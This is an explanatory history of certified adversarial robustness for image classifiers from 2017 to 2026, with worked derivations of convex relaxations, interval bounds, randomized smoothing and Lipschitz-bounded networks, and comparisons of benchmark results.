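# The Rise and Decline of Enthusiasm for Certified Adversarial Robustness, 2017 to 2026

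## Why did researchers want proofs that a classifier resists attack?

Certified adversarial robustness is a branch of machine learning in which researchers try to prove mathematically that no small change to an input can alter a classifier's answer. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs, into categories. The field took shape in 2017 and 2018. By then researchers had known for several years that tiny alterations could make accurate neural networks give absurd answers, and attackers had defeated most of the proposed defenses.

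### Adversarial examples and norm balls

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a model gives a wrong answer. In *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*, a 2019 post from the AI laboratory DeepMind, Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues showed two copies of a photograph of a three-toed sloth that a person could not tell apart. An image classifier labelled the first a sloth and the second a race car, both with more than 99% confidence. The copies differed by at most 0.0078 in each pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, or two of the 256 brightness levels that an ordinary digital image stores per colour.

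Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used simple arithmetic to explain why tiny changes to an image can mislead a classifier. A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If there are n values, the weights have average size m, and every value moves by ε in the direction that raises the sum, then the sum rises by ε × m × n. This total can be large even when ε is tiny, because a photograph has a great many values. Random noise does little harm by comparison, because its effects on the sum mostly cancel. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

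To study the problem, researchers need a threat model, a statement of what they assume the attacker can do. In the usual threat model, the attacker knows everything about the network (the "white-box" setting) and may submit any input within a set distance of the original. These inputs form a norm ball. The ℓ∞ ball limits the change to any pixel, typically to 8/255, or eight brightness levels. The ℓ2 ball limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, typically to 0.5 on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

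A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. Under the ℓ∞ limit, an attacker can shift every number by up to eight levels. An ℓ2 limit of 0.5 allows a shift of only a little over two levels per number if the change is spread evenly, but it also allows the attacker to shift a single number by half its range. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) conceded in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that few real attackers work within such limits, but a precise limit at least lets other people check a claim of robustness.

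### Why testing could not settle the question

A network's loss on an image is a number that measures how wrong its answer is. Robustness depends on the worst-case loss, the highest value anywhere in the ball. An ℓ∞ ball of 8/255 around a CIFAR-10 image contains up to 17 to the power 3,072 distinct images, a number with more than 3,700 digits, so nobody can try them all. An attack is a search through this space. The worst image that the search turns up gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss: the truth is at least that bad. When the search turns up nothing, the tester has learned only that this particular search failed. A certificate supplies a bound from the other side, a value that the loss cannot exceed at any point of the ball:

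loss found by an attack ≤ worst-case loss ≤ bound proved by a certificate

Goodfellow and Papernot (2017) argued in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* that testing which uncovers n failures shows that at least n exist, whereas an engineer who needs security wants to know that at most n do. Random trials give even weaker evidence. Carlini and colleagues considered a system that fails once in a billion cases. A million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, but an attacker can search for it deliberately.

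Adversarial training, or training a model on attacked inputs, also has this weakness. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a network that classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, and it misclassified 89.4% of the attacked images. Adversarial training reduced the error rate to 17.9%, but the test used the same quick attack as the training, and stronger attacks later succeeded.

A more careful version of adversarial training, from Madry and colleagues, looks for the network weights that minimise the average worst-case loss over the training images. Nobody can compute that worst case during training, so the method substitutes the loss that a strong attack finds, which is only a lower bound. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) explained in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* that this measured loss is lowest where the attack performs badly, so training can drift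 towards networks on which the attack fails, whether or not adversarial examples remain. Minimising an upper bound is safer, because a loose upper bound overstates the loss and training tends to avoid networks where that happens.

OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) reported that adversarial examples made for one network often fooled another that had been adversarially trained, even when direct attacks on that network failed. The training had mostly made such inputs harder to find rather than eliminating them.

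### The broken defenses of 2016 to 2018

Defensive distillation was the best-known early defense to fail. Its inventors trained one network normally, then trained a second to reproduce the first one's probabilities instead of the labels. This made the second network's output smoother and left attackers smaller gradients to follow. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner broke it with the attacks they published in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness* (2016). In February 2017 OpenAI said that only two methods, adversarial training and defensive distillation, had ever provided a significant defense, and that an attacker with more computing power could easily break both.

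The next wave of defenses appeared at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine accepted papers that reported robustness to white-box attack without proving it. Seven of the nine defenses, intentionally or not, hid the information that attacks use to search for adversarial examples, without eliminating those examples. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of the seven completely and one partially, under the threat model specified in each paper.

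The drops were large. One defense randomly resized and padded photographs. Its designers had measured 32.8% accuracy under their own strongest attack, but the new attack reduced it to zero. PixelDefend tried to clean images before classifying them, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 46% to 9%. A third defense combined adversarial training with an unusual encoding of pixel values. Its accuracy fell from 80% to 30%, well below the 47% that Madry and colleagues' plain adversarial training kept on the same dataset at the same ℓ∞ limit. The encoding made the network less robust because it weakened the attack used to generate training examples.

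Both defenses that held up were forms of adversarial training, which is evidence in that method's favour. But the 47% was an empirical robust accuracy, the share of test inputs still classified correctly under the attacks tried, which can only overstate true robustness. Athalye and colleagues left out two ICLR papers with provable claims, one of them by Raghunathan and colleagues.

Wong and Kolter (2018), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, reported that attackers had broken many defenses under review at a conference before the review period ended. They called this untenable. If fooling a classifier once can do serious harm, they wrote, attackers need only one success and are the "de-facto 'winners'". Raghunathan and colleagues asked in their abstract whether anyone could end the arms race between attackers and defenders. They looked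 for defenses that succeed against every attack in a stated class, including attacks nobody has invented yet.

### Certificates and exact verification

A certificate is a proof that a model's answer stays the same throughout a stated region around an input, usually a norm ball of some radius. A classifier that is confidently wrong about an image can still have a valid certificate for the wrong answer, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on one family of certified networks. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that are both classified correctly and certified at a stated radius.

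Certified accuracy is a lower bound on a classifier's true robust accuracy, and accuracy under attack is an upper bound. Suppose a classifier gets 90 of 100 test images right, attacks overturn 25 of those answers, and certificates cover 50 of the 90. Its robust accuracy on those images is then between 50% and 65%.

A verifier is a program that looks for the proof. It is sound if it never certifies an input that has an adversarial example within the radius. It is complete if, for every input, it finds either a proof that the network is robust or a counterexample. A sound but incomplete verifier will sometimes return "unknown" for a robust input because its bound is too loose to prove robustness. The user gets fewer certificates, but every certificate issued is valid. Unsoundness is a more serious flaw. Goodfellow and Papernot described a 2016 verifier that could handle large image classifiers,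 but only by assuming that some of a network's units were irrelevant to a given input. It could miss an adversarial example that used one of those units.

Researchers wanted a verifier with neither defect. One common type of network is built from ReLUs, which pass positive numbers through unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Once someone fixes which ReLUs are passing and which are zero, the rest of the network is linear, and standard methods solve linear problems quickly. But a network with 300 ReLUs has 2 to the power 300 such combinations, about 2 followed by 90 zeros. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains that a straightforward solver may end up considering every one.

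Katz and colleagues improved on this with *Reluplex* (2017), a solver that delays splitting the problem into cases for as long as it can. They tested it on networks from ACAS Xu, a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system, and it handled networks ten times larger than earlier methods could. They also proved that the underlying problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, which means that no known algorithm solves every instance in time that grows only polynomially with the instance's size. Better solvers could still work well on particular networks, as Reluplex had, but the result gave little reason to expect that an exact method would scale to ever larger networks.

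A more immediate problem was that exact verification was too slow to use in training. A network that hasn't been trained for robustness tends to have adversarial examples close to most images, and a verifier can only confirm that they exist. To get networks worth certifying, researchers had to train against the worst case, which meant computing it repeatedly. Raghunathan and colleagues noted that exact methods could take several hours or longer for one example, even on networks with a few hundred hidden units. At one hour per image, a single pass through MNIST's 60,000 training images would take one machine almost seven years, and training takes many passes.

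The first certified defenses gave up completeness. Raghunathan and colleagues, and independently Wong and Kolter, settled for looser upper bounds that were fast enough to compute at every training step.

### What safety researchers hoped for

People who worried about advanced AI took an early interest in this work. In a 2017 post, OpenAI described adversarial examples as "a concrete problem in AI safety" that researchers could address in the short term. If simple classifiers already behaved in ways their designers never intended, more capable systems might do so with worse results. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives careers advice, introduced an interview with DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli by suggesting that single mistakes by future autonomous systems could have very large consequences, which would make even small failure probabilities unacceptable. A proof might meet that standard, which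 average accuracy on a test set cannot.

The most hopeful statement came in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (November 2018), a research plan by Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind for training AI agents on human feedback. It proposed "safety certificates", evidence that would persuade an outside party to trust a system, such as a score on a secret test suite or a machine-checkable proof. Verified networks had grown from the small ones used for MNIST to more than a million parameters, and Leike and colleagues took this as a sign that verifying practically sized reinforcement-learning models (systems that learn by trial and reward) "might soon be within reach". Researchers could then try to prove, for example, that an agent respects its off-switch or avoids harmful side effects.

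That went far beyond the evidence. The million-parameter results concerned image classifiers and small norm balls around particular images. A property like respecting an off-switch would have to hold in every situation an agent might meet, and someone would first have to define it mathematically. Leike and colleagues recognized this second problem and suggested that a separately trained model could supply the specification, though they granted that a proof would then be only as useful as that model was accurate. They also warned that agents trained to be easy to verify might exploit loopholes in the specification.

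Kohli and colleagues were more guarded in March 2019, acknowledging that formal verification did not easily scale to modern networks. These could have hundreds of millions of parameters, a hundred times as many as the networks Leike and colleagues had pointed to. Kohli and colleagues treated a bug as any behaviour that departs from a system's specification, and they wanted to verify much more than resistance to small perturbations, including safety constraints and consistency with the laws of physics.

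Two years earlier, Goodfellow and Papernot had raised a more basic doubt, that perhaps no model would ever be both fully robust and accurate, in which case a verifier would have nothing to confirm. They added that even a good verifier checks only the neighbourhood of particular inputs, and nobody can list in advance all the natural inputs a system will face.

Kohli and colleagues said that correct behaviour is often hard to state precisely, and they proposed that future systems learn specifications from partial human descriptions and feedback. Unlike a norm ball, which can be defined in one line, a learned specification would come from machine learning and have its own errors, and the proof would depend on it.

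## How did the first certified defenses work, and what did they prove?

Raghunathan and colleagues released an early version of their defense shortly before Wong and Kolter released theirs in November 2017. A classifier gives each class a score and picks the class with the highest score. The margin is the correct class's score minus a rival's. If the margin over every rival stays above zero throughout the norm ball, no attack within the ball can change the answer. Both groups calculated a number that the margin provably never falls below, rather than the exact minimum. When that number is positive, the image has a certificate.

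### Wong and Kolter's convex relaxation

A ReLU network is linear apart from its ReLUs. Wong and Kolter replaced each ReLU with linear constraints, so that minimising a linear quantity over the resulting region became a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently.

Suppose that a ReLU's input a lies between a lowest value l and a highest value u. If both have the same sign, the ReLU is linear over the whole range and needs no approximation. If the range straddles zero, the ReLU's graph is a bent line, and Wong and Kolter allowed the output z to be anywhere in the triangle that encloses it:

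z ≥ 0, z ≥ a, z ≤ u(a − l)/(u − l)

The last constraint is the straight line joining the two ends of the graph. The triangle contains every input-output pair that the ReLU can produce and many that it can't. An imaginary attacker who can pick any point in each triangle is stronger than a real one, so if even this attacker can't push the margin below zero, no real attacker can. This method is called a convex relaxation because it replaces the exact set of outputs an attacker can reach with a larger convex set that is easier to bound.

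Solving a linear program for every image and every rival class would still be too slow for training, so Wong and Kolter used duality. Every linear program that minimises something has a companion problem, its dual, and any permitted solution of the dual gives a valid lower bound on the original minimum, though a poor solution gives a weaker bound. They showed that the dual has the form of the network run backwards, much like the backward pass that ordinary training uses to work out how to adjust the weights, so a single backward pass yields a bound.

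The dual leaves one number α, between 0 and 1, free for each ReLU whose input range straddles zero. Wong and Kolter set α = u/(u − l) rather than searching for the best values. In effect, this replaces the two lower edges of the triangle with one line, z ≥ αa, parallel to the upper edge.

The method needs l and u for every ReLU, and it computes them layer by layer. Each pixel can move by at most ε, so the input to a first-layer unit can move by at most ε times the sum of the absolute values of its weights. For each later layer, the method uses the ranges it has already found and applies the backward-pass bound to each unit as if that unit were the network's output. This step takes the most computation, and the amount grows with the number of pixels and the number of ReLUs whose ranges straddle zero.

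### A worked example

Consider a network with one input, two ReLUs and this margin:

m(x) = ReLU(x + 0.5) − ReLU(x) + 0.5, for x between −1 and 1

The original input is x = 0 and the radius is 1. The margin is 0.5 when x is below −0.5, rises to 1 at x = 0 and stays there. Its true minimum is 0.5, so the network is robust.

Interval arithmetic, the simplest way to bound a network, tracks only the lowest and highest value that each unit could take. The first ReLU outputs something between 0 and 1.5, and the second something between 0 and 1. The lowest output these ranges allow is 0 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5, so interval arithmetic gives no certificate. No real input produces that output, because x would have to be −0.5 or less for the first ReLU to output 0, and 1 for the second to output 1.

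The linear program uses the same x for both ReLUs. It lets the second ReLU output at most (x + 1)/2 and requires the first to output at least 0 and at least x + 0.5. The bound is lowest at x = −0.5, where it equals 0 − 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.25.

The one-pass dual sets α at the first ReLU to 1.5/2 = 0.75, so the first ReLU outputs at least 0.75(x + 0.5). Subtracting the second ReLU's upper limit and adding 0.5 leaves 0.25x + 0.375, which is smallest at x = −1, where it equals 0.125. Setting α to 0.5 would have given 0.25, matching the linear program, so the fixed choice makes the bound somewhat looser here.

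| Method | Lower bound on m(x) | Lower bound if the final 0.5 becomes 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| True minimum | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Linear program | 0.25 | −0.05 |
| One-pass dual | 0.125 | −0.175 |
| Interval arithmetic | −0.5 | −0.8 |

With the original constant, only interval arithmetic fails to certify the input. If the constant is 0.2 instead, the network is still robust, but the linear program's bound is −0.05, so it fails to certify the input. A better solver would not help, because −0.05 is the exact answer to the relaxed problem. At x = −0.5, the relaxation lets the second ReLU output 0.25, whereas a real ReLU would output zero.

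### Training on the bound

Every step of the calculation is differentiable, so Wong and Kolter could train a network on its worst-case margins instead of its ordinary ones. They tested a small convolutional network on MNIST at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1. Its certified error, meaning the share of test images without a correct and certified answer, was 5.82%. Its error under the strongest attack they tried was 4.11%, so the true worst-case error lies between those figures. On unaltered images its error was 1.80%, compared with 1.07% for the same design with ordinary training. The attack raised the ordinary network's error to 81.68%, and the method could not certify any of that network's answers.

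Training also made the network easier to certify. The relaxation is inexact only for ReLUs whose inputs could be either negative or positive, and few of those remained after training. Accuracy fell more on Fashion-MNIST, a harder dataset of clothing images. Error on unaltered images rose from 9.36% to 21.73%, and certified error was 34.53%.

A deployed classifier has no correct label to check against, but it can run the same check on its own answer and flag any input that fails. Wong and Kolter proved that this flags every altered input within the radius if the alteration changes a correct answer into a wrong one, though it also raises false alarms. Their method was too slow for large photographs. The MNIST network took five hours to train on one graphics processor, between a hundred and a thousand times the computation of ordinary training.

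### Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang's gradient bound

Raghunathan and colleagues bounded how fast the margin can change. In a linear classifier, the weights determine how far a small change can move the margin. In a neural network the gradient plays their part, but it varies from point to point. Defenses that made it small only at the training images had left steep slopes nearby for attackers to use. Raghunathan and colleagues instead took the largest gradient anywhere in the ball:

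margin in the ball ≥ margin at the image − ε × (largest sum of absolute gradient entries in the ball)

In a network with one hidden layer, the gradient depends on the image only through the slopes of the ReLUs, each of which is 0 or 1. Raghunathan and colleagues let each slope sᵢ take any value from 0 to 1, whether or not some image in the ball produces that combination. The largest gradient is then at most the maximum of

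the sum over i and j of tⱼ Wᵢⱼ vᵢ sᵢ

Here Wᵢⱼ is the weight from pixel j to hidden unit i, vᵢ is the difference between that unit's weights for the two classes, and tⱼ, between −1 and 1, is the direction in which pixel j moves.

This problem is quadratic, because it multiplies unknowns together, and it resembles MAXCUT, an NP-hard graph problem. Raghunathan and colleagues borrowed a well-known approximation for MAXCUT. They put the unknowns and a constant 1 into a single vector. The objective depends only on the products of pairs of entries, which form a matrix with no negative eigenvalues and diagonal entries of at most 1. The approximation allows every matrix with those two properties, including ones that no vector could produce. The result is a semidefinite program, a convex problem that solvers can handle. Its maximum is at least as large as the original problem's, so the certificate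 remains valid.

Each of these programs took about ten minutes to solve, too long for a training step, so here too the dual was essential. It gives the bound

D × λ⁺(M − diag(c)) + the sum of max(cᵢ, 0)

where M is a matrix built from the network's weights, D is its number of rows, and λ⁺ is the largest eigenvalue, or zero if all are negative. Multiplied by ε/4, this limits how far the margin can fall. Any choice of the numbers c gives a valid bound, so Raghunathan and colleagues adjusted c along with the weights, which required only a largest-eigenvalue calculation at each step.

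The bound on the gradient is the same for every image, so one calculation per pair of classes is enough for the whole dataset. But using it means assuming the slope is at its steepest all the way to the edge of the ball. In the worked example, the margin at x = 0 is 1, the steepest slope is 1 and the radius is 1, so the lower bound on the margin is 0 and the input just misses a certificate.

On MNIST at the same ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, Raghunathan and colleagues reached 35% certified error and 4.2% error on unaltered images. Their certified error was far higher than Wong and Kolter's 5.82%, but Raghunathan's method applied only to networks with one hidden layer. When Wong and Kolter trained a network of the same design for a fairer comparison, their certified error rose to 26%.

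Each group's method did poorly on the other's network. The linear-programming bound gave 99% certified error on Raghunathan and colleagues' network, and the semidefinite bound gave 93% on Wong and Kolter's. Attacks fooled those networks on only 15% and 22% of images, respectively. A high certified error could therefore mean either that a network was fragile or only that it had been trained for a different proof method.

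Raghunathan and colleagues were optimistic that training could produce networks that are easy to verify. Programmers can write programs with this property, even though verifying an arbitrary program is impossible in general. The researchers hoped that better certificates and clearer specifications would lead to "finally closing the chapter on adversarial vulnerabilities in the visual domain".

### Why looser bounds trained better networks

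In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) trained networks using interval bounds and got better results than the more sophisticated methods. Wong and Kolter had earlier dismissed interval arithmetic as almost useless. For one small random network, it gave bounds of −11.68 and 13.47 on an output that varied only between 1.81 and 1.85.

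Gowal and colleagues' method tracks the midpoint μ and half-width r of each unit's range. A linear layer with weights W and constants b turns μ into Wμ + b and r into |W|r, where |W| is the matrix of absolute weights. The method then applies the ReLU to each end of the range. This takes about as much computation as running the network twice. On a small MNIST network, a pass through the training data took 3.5 seconds, compared with two minutes for an improved version of Wong and Kolter's method. Gowal and colleagues started with a radius of zero and raised it slowly, because training tended to fail otherwise.

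Training with interval bounds cut the best certified error for a single network on MNIST from 3.67% to 2.23% at radius 0.1, and on CIFAR-10 from 78.22% to 67.96% at radius 8/255. Those figures came from a slow, more exact verifier run after training, but intervals alone gave 2.92% and 68.44%. The two sets of results were close because the networks had adapted to the crude interval bound during training. Wong and Kolter's approach still did better on CIFAR-10 at the smaller radius of 2/255.

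Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, trained the same MNIST network with several relaxations at radius 0.3. Intervals gave 86.8% certified accuracy, and the relaxation that Wong and Kolter used gave 69.8%. Jovanović and colleagues proved that, with perfect optimisation, a strictly tighter relaxation could never do worse, so the problem had to be in the training. Some tight relaxations make the training loss jump suddenly as the weights change. Others, apparently including Wong and Kolter's, make the loss so sensitive to the weights that it is hard to find good solutions by gradient descent. Intervals have neither problem, and *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) reported that they still outperformed more precise relaxations in practice.

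So better proofs did not automatically produce better certified networks. Intervals were fast to compute, but that speed did not make it practical to certify networks on large photographs. Gowal and colleagues trained a network on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, with the images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. At a radius of 1/255, the network had 93.87% certified error, and it misclassified 84.04% of unaltered images.

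### Certificates from random noise

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) showed how to certify large networks without analysing their layers. Differential privacy is a way to publish statistics about a database without exposing anyone's record. It adds enough random noise that changing one record can at most multiply the probability of any result by a factor K and add a small constant δ. Lecuyer and colleagues treated an image as the database and its pixels as the records, and they chose the noise so that the same limit held for any change to the image up to a given ℓ2 length.

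Let pA be the top class's score, averaged over the noise, and pB the runner-up's, both between 0 and 1. A permitted change can lower the top score no further than (pA − δ)/K and raise the runner-up's no higher than K × pB + δ. The answer therefore cannot change if

pA > K² × pB + (1 + K) × δ

Lecuyer and colleagues used K ≈ 2.72 and δ = 0.05. With these values and only two classes, the top class needs an average score of about 0.90.

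The privacy guarantee holds for any later calculation that uses only the noisy data, so the part of the network after the noise can have any design. For ImageNet, Lecuyer and colleagues placed a small noisy network in front of Inception-v3, an existing Google classifier. Accuracy on unaltered photographs fell from 77.5% to 68.3%, and certified accuracy was 59% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.09. This was the first certified ImageNet classifier, though the radius was tiny. An attacker limited to that radius could shift one colour value by 23 brightness levels, or every value by less than a twentieth of a level.

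### The tight radius

The radius was small partly because the proof was loose. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the largest radius that this kind of information can support. They started with any base classifier f and built a smoothed classifier g. To classify an image x, g considers copies of x with random Gaussian (bell-curve) noise of standard deviation σ added to every value, and returns the class that f most often assigns to them. Cohen and colleagues proved that g's answer stays the same for every change of ℓ2 length less than

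R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here pA is a lower bound on the probability that f gives a noisy copy the top class, and pB is an upper bound on the probability of any other class. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point with a fraction p of the area under the standard bell curve to its left, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33.

The proof is easiest to follow with two classes, A and B. Suppose f classifies a fraction pA of the noisy copies of x as A. When an attacker changes x, all the noisy copies shift by the same amount. Cohen and colleagues looked for the base classifier with this pA that would lose the most A classifications after the shift. That classifier assigns B to the points whose probability increases by the largest factor, which are those furthest in the direction of the attack. The worst-case f is therefore linear, with a flat boundary between A and B perpendicular to the attack.

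If a fraction pA of the original cloud lies on the A side, the boundary is σ × Φ⁻¹(pA) from x. A keeps its majority until the centre of the cloud reaches the boundary, so any attack shorter than that distance fails. With any other base classifier that fits the observed probabilities, A keeps its majority for at least the same distance. The radius is also tight, because if only pA is known about f, then f could be this linear classifier, and a slightly longer attack would succeed.

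With two classes, pB is 1 − pA and the formula becomes R = σ × Φ⁻¹(pA). If σ is 0.5 and pA is at least 0.99, then R is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. Here the privacy-based condition certifies a radius of only about 0.28, even with the best choice of K and δ.

Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it by sampling. They ran 100 noisy copies of the input through f to guess the top class, then 100,000 fresh copies to count how often f chose that class. They used the count to calculate a lower limit for pA that has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high, and they set pB to 1 − pA. If the limit exceeded one half, the procedure returned the class and its radius, and otherwise it abstained. Because the limit can be too high, each certificate carries that small risk of error even though the theorem is certain.

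### The 2019 results and the height of optimism

Cohen and colleagues used a standard 50-layer network as f. They trained it on noisy photographs, because a network that has seen only clean ones classifies noisy ones badly. On 500 full-resolution ImageNet photographs, they reported these results:

| ℓ2 radius | Noise σ | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
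| 1 | 0.5 | 37% | 57% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 19% | 57% |
| 3 | 1 | 12% | 44% |

The noise level σ and clean accuracy given for radius 2 are probably misprints. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies agree, sampling can certify a radius of at most about 3.8σ, or 1.9 when σ is 0.5. A σ of 1, with 44% clean accuracy, would be consistent with a radius of 2.

These radii are several times larger than 0.09. At radius 1, an attacker could change one value across its full range, or a thousand values by eight levels each. Random guessing on ImageNet is right 0.1% of the time. No other kind of certificate worked on full-size ImageNet photographs.

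The theorem holds for any f, which raised hopes further. Earlier methods depended on the details of a network's layers and activation functions, and training against their bounds restricted what the network could learn. Cohen and colleagues compared smoothing with the improved version of Wong and Kolter's method on CIFAR-10. Smoothing certified more images at all but the smallest radii when both methods used the same small network. It certified more at every radius when f was a larger network that the older method could not handle.

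Anyone who could build a classifier that worked well on noisy images could now make it certifiably robust, whatever its size or design. Cohen and colleagues wrote that this reduced an unsolved problem to "the comparably solved domain of supervised learning". Image classifiers had been improving for years, so certified accuracy could be expected to improve with them. Cohen and colleagues also suspected that other kinds of noise would give similar guarantees for other norms, including ℓ∞.

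But the radius was already tight, so a better proof could not enlarge it without using more information about f. Larger certificates would require either more noise, which had already lowered clean accuracy from 67% to 44%, or base classifiers that were more accurate on noisy inputs.

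## How far have certificates for image classifiers come, and what do they leave unprotected?

After 2019, the largest gains on ImageNet came from making the base classifier better at recognising noisy photographs. Smoothing works with any base classifier, so in 2020 Hadi Salman and colleagues built one by combining a denoiser, which cleans up each noisy copy, with an ordinary classifier, which labels the result. Their denoisers were too weak to beat networks trained directly on noisy images. By 2022, diffusion models offered much better denoisers. These image generators learn to turn random noise into pictures by removing the noise step by step.

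### Denoising with a diffusion model

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, joined a public diffusion model to a public classifier and retrained neither. A diffusion model learns from mixtures of the form √α × image + √(1 − α) × noise, where α falls from 1 towards 0 as the picture dissolves. Smoothing adds noise of standard deviation σ to an intact image. After rescaling, the two match when

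σ² = (1 − α)/α

Carlini and colleagues therefore picked the stage with that α, multiplied the noisy copy by √α and ran the model once to estimate the clean image. A diffusion model repeats this step hundreds of times to generate a picture, but repeating it here made the classifier less accurate. Each repetition adds a little fresh noise, which can only destroy information about the original.

The combination correctly classified 82.8% of 1,000 unaltered ImageNet photographs and certified 71.1% of them at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet at four ℓ2 radii. The middle row shows the best accuracy that any network trained specially for smoothing had reached at each radius.

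| Method | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| Best specially trained network, by 2022 | 57% | 44.6% | 30.4% | 23.4% |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

The advantage disappears at larger radii, which need heavier noise. The public models were also trained on more data than the earlier networks, which probably accounts for part of the gain. Diffusion has kept its lead on ImageNet, where *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reported a method that beat every competitor except those using diffusion models. The new method ran 9 to 12 times faster than the diffusion-based ones.

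### Lipschitz-bounded networks

A smoothed classifier needs thousands of passes through a network for each certificate. A Lipschitz-bounded network needs one. Its designers build it so that they know a Lipschitz bound L, a limit on how much the output can change per unit of change in the input. If the top class leads the runner-up by some margin, then

certified ℓ2 radius = margin / (√2 × L)

An attack of length δ moves the list of class scores by a distance of at most L × δ. The attacker gains most by splitting that movement equally between lowering the top score and raising the second-highest. Each score then moves by at most L × δ/√2, so the margin between them shrinks by at most √2 × L × δ. With L = 1 and a margin of 0.5, the certified radius is about 0.35.

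A large margin guarantees little robustness without a small Lipschitz constant L. Brau and colleagues compared two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary network had a margin of 10.2, but a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of about 0.07 was enough to erase it. The Lipschitz-bounded network had a certified radius of about 0.24.

Multiplying the layers' bounds gives a valid L for the whole network, but it also multiplies any overestimates. If each of 32 layers has a bound 10% too high, the total is 21 times too high and the certified radius is 21 times too small. Designers avoid this with orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without stretching it. Keeping the matrices orthogonal during training was slow, which kept the networks fairly small.

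Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, scaled the approach to two billion parameters. At each training step they multiplied every weight matrix by a small rotation, which kept it orthogonal apart from tiny errors that they corrected once per pass through the data. They also replaced convolutions, which networks usually use to combine neighbouring pixels. They proved that a convolution on a single channel preserves all distances only if it shifts the image, possibly flipping its sign, so their network shifts some channels by one position and uses the orthogonal matrices to mix the channels.

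On ImageNet, the largest model reached 41.2% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 (about 0.14) and 57.0% accuracy on unaltered images. The previous best certified accuracy without smoothing was 40.7%, from a network with 86 million parameters and extra generated training images. The improvement was larger at radius 1, from 14.2% to 22.4%, but smoothing had already reached 54.3% there.

Lipschitz-bounded networks did better on CIFAR-10. In 2021 a leading one reached a certified accuracy of 61.4% at radius 36/255 and 32.1% at 108/255. With generated training images, LipNeXt raised these to 81.7% and 55.8%, with 92.7% accuracy on unaltered images. Smoothing was still ahead at the larger radius. Carlini and colleagues had used it, also with extra data, to certify 65.5% at radius 0.5. Their certified accuracy at 108/255, or about 0.42, must be at least that high, since certified accuracy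 can't rise as the radius grows.

Smoothing's main source of error is a small, quantifiable chance of a false certificate, which Hu and colleagues consider unacceptable for security-critical uses. Lipschitz certificates avoid this chance in theory, but the programs that compute them can contain errors. Brau and colleagues describe a formal check that found exploitable flaws in one well-known certifier. In one demonstration, it certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at radius 1.58 even though attacks succeeded within that distance. A popular way of calculating a layer's bound also approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes L too small and the certificate too large. Brau and colleagues add that LipNeXt trains in low-precision arithmetic, which makes its bound depend on rounding throughout the system.

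### The gap at ℓ∞ 8/255

All the results so far in this section are for ℓ2. At the standard ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, Gowal and colleagues certified 32% of images in 2018. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues raised this to about 40% in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022), using a network designed to have a Lipschitz bound in ℓ∞, but the network classified only about 55% of unaltered images correctly. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (February 2026) still described Lipschitz-based methods as the "unquestioned state-of-the-art" at this radius, and left this radius out when comparing its gains with those of other methods.

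Adversarial training has reached much higher empirical robust accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues obtained 74% on CIFAR-10 in 2024 at the same ℓ∞ limit, and Brau and colleagues cite this as the best empirical result. The 40% is a guaranteed minimum, but a stronger attack could lower the 74%. Nobody has proved a useful minimum for the adversarially trained network, so its true advantage is unknown.

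More data helps both approaches, but training on it takes a lot of computation. Training the 74% network took 300 million generated images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that robustness would level off near 90%, and that reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, a billion times as many. For Lipschitz-bounded networks, Brau and colleagues cite a finding that doubling the training set adds about five percentage points of certified accuracy on CIFAR-10.

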